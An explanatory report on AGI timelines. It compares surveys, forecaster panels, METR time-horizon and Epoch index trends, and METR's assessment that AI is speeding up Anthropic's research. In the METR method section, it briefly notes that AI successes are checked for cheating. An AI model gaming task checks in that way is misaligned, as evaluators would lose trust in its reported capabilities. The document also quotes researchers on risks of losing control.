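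Survey results are also slow to be published. The respondents who gave 2042 answered in December 2024, but their answers came out 21 months later. The field had changed substantially by then. GPT-5, for example, was released after they answered. The 2023 survey took two years to reach a journal. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described its estimate of 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey, more than a year after researchers had given AI Impacts an earlier date.

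Opinion about when AGI will arrive doesn't always move in one direction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date moved two years later between early 2025 and February 2026. Correcting for the delay by assuming that the median kept moving five years closer every 14 months would put it at about 2033 in December 2026, but that trend may not have continued.

### Panels of forecasters

Researchers know how AI works, but few have much practice at prediction. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular panel that combines AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry with "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting political and economic events.

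Its panelists answered the AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did. AGI here means a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

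*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If agreement does come, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Those dates leave out the 20% chance that agreement doesn't come this century. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (These are rough figures, because the median answers to two questions needn't belong to the same person.)

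The question is also about what panelists will say, which may lag behind what machines can do. The imagined coder that soon forgets everything would divide such a panel, possibly for years. This indirect style of question has already confused readers of another result. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario for 2030 as the closest match, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave the scenario a 23% chance, as a reader explains in the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could predict that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario while being almost certain that rapid progress would not happen. The institute corrected its report.

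The panel's date of 2050 is eight years later than the AI Impacts figure of 2042, though two differences between the surveys should have made it earlier. The panel's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work, requires only the 90th percentile and allows a higher cost. The panelists also answered 16 months later than the last AI Impacts respondents, after a period of rapid progress. The explanation must lie in who answered or in how the questions were set up, and the averaging in the AI Impacts figure may be part of it.

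The panel may be too cautious about the near future. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete with a given success rate. The median expert predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much.

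Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, gives much earlier dates. In February 2026 its users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. Nearly 2,000 people had contributed to the forecast. In 2020 the median forecast was 50 years away.

Metaculus counts a system as AGI if it passes four tests. It must pass as a person in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to tell the difference, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, score highly on a large set of exam questions and solve programming problems. 80,000 Hours criticises this definition as both too strict and too loose. The model car test could delay the date by years if robotics lags, even after AI can do most office work. But a system might pass all four tests and still be unable to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea. Metaculus users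 also aren't a neutral sample, because people who forecast AGI in their spare time are unusually interested in AI.

Two groups of forecasters with proven records have estimated when AGI will arrive, using roughly the same definition, and their results differ widely. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, a small team with an exceptional forecasting record, gave it about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains some of the difference. Samotsvety's members had also studied AI much more closely. That may have made them better informed, or the team may have attracted people who already thought AI was a big deal. Success at predicting near-term events such as next year's elections is also only limited evidence that forecasters can predict a technology nobody has seen.

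### The forecasts on one scale

The table shows how likely each group thought its milestone was by the start and end of the five-to-ten-year window. Only the 20% was published for one of these dates. The rest are limits inferred from figures for other years, since an event is at least as likely to have happened by a later year as by an earlier one. For instance, Samotsvety's 28% by 2030 means at least 28% by 2031.

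| Group and date of answers | Milestone | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | HLMI | 20% | 20–50% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Full automation of labour | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | HLMI | Under 50% | Under 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Under 20% | Under 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Under 40% | Under 40% |
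| Metaculus, February 2026 | Four tests | 25–50% | At least 50% |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | Four tests | At least 28% | At least 28% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Four tests | Under 25% | Under 25% |

Estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 range from under 10% to at least 50%. Of these groups, only the Metaculus users clearly thought AGI more likely than not by then, and they were predicting a system that might not be able to do most remote jobs. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a much more useful system and gave it less than a 20% chance. The two forecasts were made only about three months apart, so old data doesn't explain the difference.

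Even so, no group's figure rules out AGI within ten years, and the lowest figure comes from the question whose wording seems to have distorted the answers most.

### Individual researchers

Surveys don't show why respondents answered as they did, so people often turn to famous researchers. Three of the most prominent now talk more about the dangers of AGI than about when it will arrive.

Geoffrey Hinton had long thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. In May 2023 he changed this to five to 20 years, "without much confidence", which means between 2028 and 2043. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Anyone who accepts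 the 10% figure must also give at least a 10% chance that AI will be capable of killing all humans by 2036.

Yoshua Bengio has changed his forecast in a similar way. In 2023, he gave much the same range as Hinton. In a 2025 TED talk, he said that researchers had once expected such AI to take decades or centuries, but that it "might be just in a few years".

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, estimated in October 2023 that there was a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures the energy of a star. Such an AI would be superintelligent. In September 2026 he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His view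 may not have changed much, because a person who gives superintelligence a 15% chance by 2030 could already call the risk meaningful.

Two other well-known researchers are known as sceptics. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence. In March 2024 he said human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer, but by October his estimate was several years to a decade. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. By AGI he meant a system that could do any economically valuable job at least as well as a person.

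In October 2025, Karpathy said AGI was a decade away, which puts it in 2035, within the five-to-ten-year window. Many people took his remark as a rebuke to the industry because company leaders were talking about two or three years. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects it about 15 years later than Karpathy does.

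## How are near-term dates derived from measured progress?

Three forecasting methods start from measurements of the computing power that developers can afford, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, or AI's scores across many tests. In each case, a forecaster estimates how fast the quantity is growing and when it will reach a level chosen to represent AGI. The growth rate is usually based on data, but the level is much harder to justify.

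### Biological anchors

In a 2020 model for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when somebody could afford that much. The model takes almost no account of what AI systems can do.

Cotra took the brain's speed to be roughly 10^15 operations a second, though estimates differ by several factors of ten. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion (10^9) seconds, so growing up and learning a profession takes a brain about 10^24 operations. This is the lowest of her "anchors". The highest covers all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors since the first neurons evolved, about 10^41 operations. The middle anchors are estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's capacity with known methods. These vary widely, because a system that learns within a second whether it has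 done well needs far less training than one that has to wait months. Cotra gave the middle anchors most of the weight.

She then projected chip prices, the efficiency of algorithms and the budget of the largest training run. She expected prices to halve and the other two to double every two to three years, until budgets approached a limit set by the size of the economy. Before that limit, the computing power developers can afford grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a requirement ten times higher delays the date by about two and a half years, and the dates implied by the lowest and highest anchors are more than 40 years apart. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, those dates are 17 years apart.

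Cotra's weighted average of the anchors gave a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the level of capability she thought was needed. AI able to automate AI research might be enough to transform the economy soon afterwards. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and AI had improved faster than she expected. None of these reasons came from a new measurement of the brain. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computing power now give central estimates in the 2030s.

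Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the lowest anchor, and GPT-4 was not AGI. This is only weak evidence against Cotra's model, which gave that anchor a low weight because machines learn less efficiently than children. A more serious problem is that developers might be able to afford enough computing power to train an AGI long before anyone knows how to train one.

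### METR's time horizon

METR measures what AI systems can already do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR's researchers (2025) introduced the method, expresses an AI's ability as the length of task it can complete. The procedure has five steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out:

1. Collect more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically.
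2. Pay skilled people to do them as quickly as possible, and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, METR has to rely on experts' estimates instead.
3. Run the AI six times on each task, and check its successes for cheating.
4. Fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time people needed.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as:

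chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one-half. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed.

The table gives METR's results for some leading models, with 95% confidence intervals for two of them. METR has enlarged its set of tasks several times, so earlier and later figures are not strictly comparable.

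| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5–55) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

From GPT-4 to Mythos, the horizon grew about 270-fold in three years. That is eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

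The recent figures are very uncertain. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that are too hard for it, and METR had nearly run out of these by its *February 2026 progress report*. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. *How to game the METR plot* adds that success on a few of the longest tasks, even by luck, can raise a model's estimated horizon. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had when it tested Mythos.

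METR therefore added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a press account of that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

### 50% and 80% reliability

A 50% success rate would be too low for most jobs. METR uses it because it can measure the middle of the curve most precisely, but it also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* in The Decoder. For Mythos, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours.

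Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% reliability a low bar and points out that there is no data for 95% or 99%. If the curve through Mythos's two figures held at higher reliability, Mythos's horizon would be about half an hour at 95% and four minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish such figures because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at lower reliability, since the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

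An AI's chance of success on a particular task can be well above or below 50%, even when the task's length matches the AI's 50% horizon. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again could help with the mixed third, but a person would still have to do the tasks it always failed.

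### Extrapolating to a work-year

A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times Mythos's 16 hours. Reaching it takes seven doublings (2^7 is 128), so the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

In January, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time was 89 days since 2024, but 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Several later estimates are close to four months. The table applies all three rates from mid-March 2026.

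| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches a work-year | 80% horizon reaches a work-year | 80% horizon reaches an insider's work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | June 2028 | April 2029 |
| Four months | July 2028 | April 2029 | June 2030 |
| 196 days | December 2029 | March 2031 | December 2032 |

The last column adjusts for METR's human testers being new to each task. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, suggests that someone who knows the software well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. If that were always true, an insider's 2,000-hour work-year would take a newcomer 20,000 hours, so the AI would need a horizon ten times as long.

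An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the date. At four months per doubling, the confidence interval for Mythos gives dates between December 2027 and October 2028 for the 50% horizon. Even a tenfold error shifts the date by only 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. The growth rate has a larger effect, and it may change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and developers reinforce what works. Companies could scale it up quickly because they had been spending so little on it. The post therefore predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

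If the doubling time rose from four months to seven at the end of 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a work-year in September 2029 instead of July 2028. The reported doubling time in November was 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. Growth could also speed up if AI is accelerating its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a study in which METR concluded that this is happening at Anthropic.

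METR reports that steady exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. A curve that levels off is harder to test because its early part looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Why a work-year horizon is not AGI

All but one of the dates in the table fall before the five-to-ten-year window opens at the end of 2031. This helps explain why people who rely on METR's graph often expect AGI sooner than the surveys suggest. But they have to assume that an AI able to complete year-long software tasks could also do most other mental work.

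METR says that even a horizon of a full working day wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. It expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several factors of ten. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. An area whose horizon is 1,000 times shorter than another's is ten doublings behind, or more than three years at four months per doubling.

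Software is also unusually good for training AI because a computer can check whether a program works, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin lists differences between METR's tasks and real ones that METR's researchers acknowledge. In METR's tasks, the AI doesn't have to work or compete with anyone, it rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and few mistakes have lasting consequences. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He also objects that METR's human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people. METR replies to part of this objection by describing them as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but that doesn't address how realistic the tasks are.

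Witkin's conclusion goes too far, because a system that could finish a year's programming unaided would change at least one large profession. It might also speed up AI research, although Wiblin points out that programming is only part of that work and a shrinking share of what the staff do. The November update covered some of the other work. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

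A year-long horizon will be hard even to measure. To time one person on one such task, METR would have to pay them for a year, and the horizon could double several times before they finished. Breaking the work into short pieces wouldn't help, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In a long task, each step must depend on what the worker learned earlier.

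A shorter horizon may be more useful as a warning sign. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reassess their plans when AI can complete several-week software projects on its own. If the four-month trend from Mythos continues, the 50% horizon would reach four work weeks (160 hours) in April 2027.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of work. It combines results from about 40 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score per model. A simple average wouldn't work, because developers test different models on different benchmarks, and new benchmarks are usually harder than old ones.

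Epoch instead estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Its formula has the same shape as METR's curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's results show how much the two benchmarks differ in difficulty, so Epoch can place all three models on one scale.

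Epoch set the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

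Wiblin says that growth became two to three times faster when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived in September 2024. He notes that other analyses of the data show less acceleration. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an April 2026 report found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Marcus uses the ECI to argue for calm, because Mythos, whose result on METR's graph caused alarm, was close to the index's existing trend.

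At 14 points a year, the best model would score about 241 at the end of 2031 and 311 at the end of 2036. The increase by 2031 would be almost twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. But nobody has established which score would amount to AGI. Giving the benchmarks to people wouldn't establish that score, because a typical professional would fail expert questions in other fields yet pass some tests that AI fails. The index also can't measure abilities that no benchmark covers, such as learning a job over several months.

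One way to avoid choosing an ECI score that counts as AGI is to convert the index into time horizons. Among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Growth of 14 points a year would therefore double the horizon every 4.3 months, close to METR's own trend. But this method still requires choosing a time horizon that counts as AGI.

### Naam's comparison with real work

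In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared these projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The ECI predicts horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He calculates that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated real task lengths more than a hundredfold, though its authors had warned of a gap and have since revised their forecasts.

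OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post with a sequel in November, uses data from requests that researchers had made to coding agents. An AI system estimated how long a person would have needed for each task and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases with an unclear outcome. The tasks came from real work, but their lengths and the agents' successes were partly an AI's judgement. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

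The sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of November, gives these success rates for agents working on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. The success rates would understate the improvement if researchers handed over harder work of the same length,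 and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

METR's caveats account for much of the gap that Naam found. METR's tasks are clear and self-contained, and AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when the check is automatic. Naam accepts that the difference between newcomers and insiders could explain a factor of up to ten, which would leave a gap of 3.3 times at OpenAI and 4.1 times at Google. Some requests also fail because the instructions are ambiguous or the tools are broken. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for such failures and says that they don't change his main conclusions.

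METR published its November update on the same day as Naam's article, and Naam credits METR with trying to close the gap by using more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor also welcomed the change.

A constant 33-fold gap would delay AGI by only about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. The evidence of widening comes from OpenAI alone, since Google has published data for only one period.

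Fitting METR's type of curve to the rates in the table gives a rough check. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two groups, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would mean a doubling time of almost 19 months, because the agents got much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones.

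If the trends continue, the 50% trend reaches a work-year in November 2030 and the 80% trend reaches it in 2046. The 2046 date is extremely sensitive to small changes in the data, because it relies on extrapolating the fitted curve to tasks far shorter than those in the table. If October's success rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper, and the 80% trend would have reached a work-year in 2034.

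## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Projections from benchmark scores and time horizons mostly assume that AI will keep improving at its recent rate. Progress should speed up once AI does much of the work of improving AI, and AGI would then arrive earlier than the trends suggest. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

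### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published their findings on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the report at length. The material METR saw included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for different kinds of training, records of efficiency gains, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

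The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Until October 2025, the scores of the company's models rose by about 15 points a year. Since then they have risen by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for this speedup is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's researchers, who also weighed evidence they couldn't publish, judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

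METR's estimate of the speed-up depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

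Doubling the pace of progress would shorten the wait for AGI considerably, even if the pace never increased again. At 1.9 times the old rate, progress that would have taken five to ten years takes 2.6 to 5.3 years. Someone who expected AGI in 2036 on the old trend would now expect it in about 2032, if the faster pace lasts and the index measures progress towards AGI.

### How much of the increase comes from AI?

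METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its researchers guess that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration, but they stress how uncertain this is. They think other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

If the old rate is 1 and the current rate is 1.9, the excess is 0.9. The part of the pace that AI explains is then:

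1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Anthropic would be progressing about 1.7 times as fast as before if AI's help were the only thing that had changed. The table repeats the calculation for METR's range of total speeds and for different shares.

| Total pace | AI causes 50% of the excess | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 | 3.00 |

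With AI's help, a year's progress would take about ten and a half months at a speedup factor of 1.15 and less than five months at 2.6.

Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, has colleagues at METR who worked on the study, but she took no part in it and hasn't seen the full version. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information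 and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but found it hard to say by how much.

METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it should. At least its researchers don't seem to have found what they hoped or expected to find. According to thezvi, they had not expected substantial acceleration. They reasoned in their summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that research gets harder and progress depends on growth in computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

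### Other explanations

Anthropic may simply have been late to benefit from reasoning models, which had already sped up OpenAI's progress. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), soon after METR published its study. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. Epoch AI also links the acceleration in its measures to reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company's pace has doubled only once, but it should have quadrupled if reasoning models and then coding agents had each doubled it.

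METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, since a company can move computing power from one kind of training to another without increasing the total any faster. METR's researchers saw how much went to each kind, so they may have good reasons for rejecting the explanation, but those reasons aren't public. Their own account is possible, but it is more complicated than a single cause that lasted all year. If other causes drove much of the acceleration in late 2025 and AI drives most of it now, the other causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew.

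A jump in model size could explain part of the change. Anthropic's Mythos models are a new family, larger than its earlier Opus models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's chart by model family and found that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. If AI still accounts for 80% of the increase in the growth rate, it would be multiplying the earlier rate by about 1.5 instead of 1.7.

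Anthropic's own figures from the spring support the idea of a jump. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of earlier models, which is about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, a smaller model released later, was only about one point above that trend. If Mythos had already made Anthropic's researchers much faster, one might expect Opus 4.7 to have benefited too, although a few weeks may be too short for better tools to affect the next model.

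### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute, and AI's help to researchers speeds up only the software. If software accounts for half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If it accounts for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three, partly because AI may not explain the whole speed-up.
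2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time. Suppose that the two matter equally, so that output rises with the square root of each. If AI adds nothing to the computing power, doubling the output requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour needed to maintain the new pace keeps rising. After several months it might be about ten times the old amount.

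Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Hiring nine more people for every researcher would achieve less, because large teams coordinate badly.

The result is sensitive to the first number. With METR's 1.7 instead of 2, software would have to improve 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast, which would require about four to six times as much labour. If AI had raised the overall pace by only 20%, the labour required would be 1.7 to 2 times as much. The result depends just as much on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If experiments matter more, even a tenfold gain in labour would not be enough.

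Anthropic's staff give an answer similar to Cotra's. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and one person's gain doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company.

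METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In its 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In February, METR (2026) reported that a follow-up with 57 developers had lost some developers and tasks from its sample, and that AI may have helped most with those. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as negative. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

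Other estimates from 2026 are much lower. A survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Mythos was announced, puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Around the same time, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

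Counting code gives a higher estimate, at least at first sight. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. But coding is only part of research, and AI may write longer or worse code than people do. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

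| Period in 2026 | What the estimate covers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Value of work, reported by 349 technical workers | 1.4–2 times |
| Before Mythos | Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6 times |
| April to June | Output per Anthropic researcher, by Kwa's calculation | More than 2 times |
| October | Researchers' labour at Anthropic, by Cotra's calculation | About 10 times |
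| October | Productivity reported by Anthropic's staff | About 12 times |

These estimates measure different things, so they needn't agree exactly. But if 1.6 in the spring and ten in the autumn are both roughly right, AI became vastly more useful to researchers in about half a year. Better internal models could explain that. Alternatively, Cotra's figure may be too high because it starts from an overall acceleration that AI only partly caused.

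### What the companies measure

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise Claude when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

If the index measures shares of working time, this automation can't explain most of METR's result. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. The rest of METR's result would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%. METR's interviews support this, since staff said that assistance mattered more than fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

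Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it around February 2027. Both dates would be too early if the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first.

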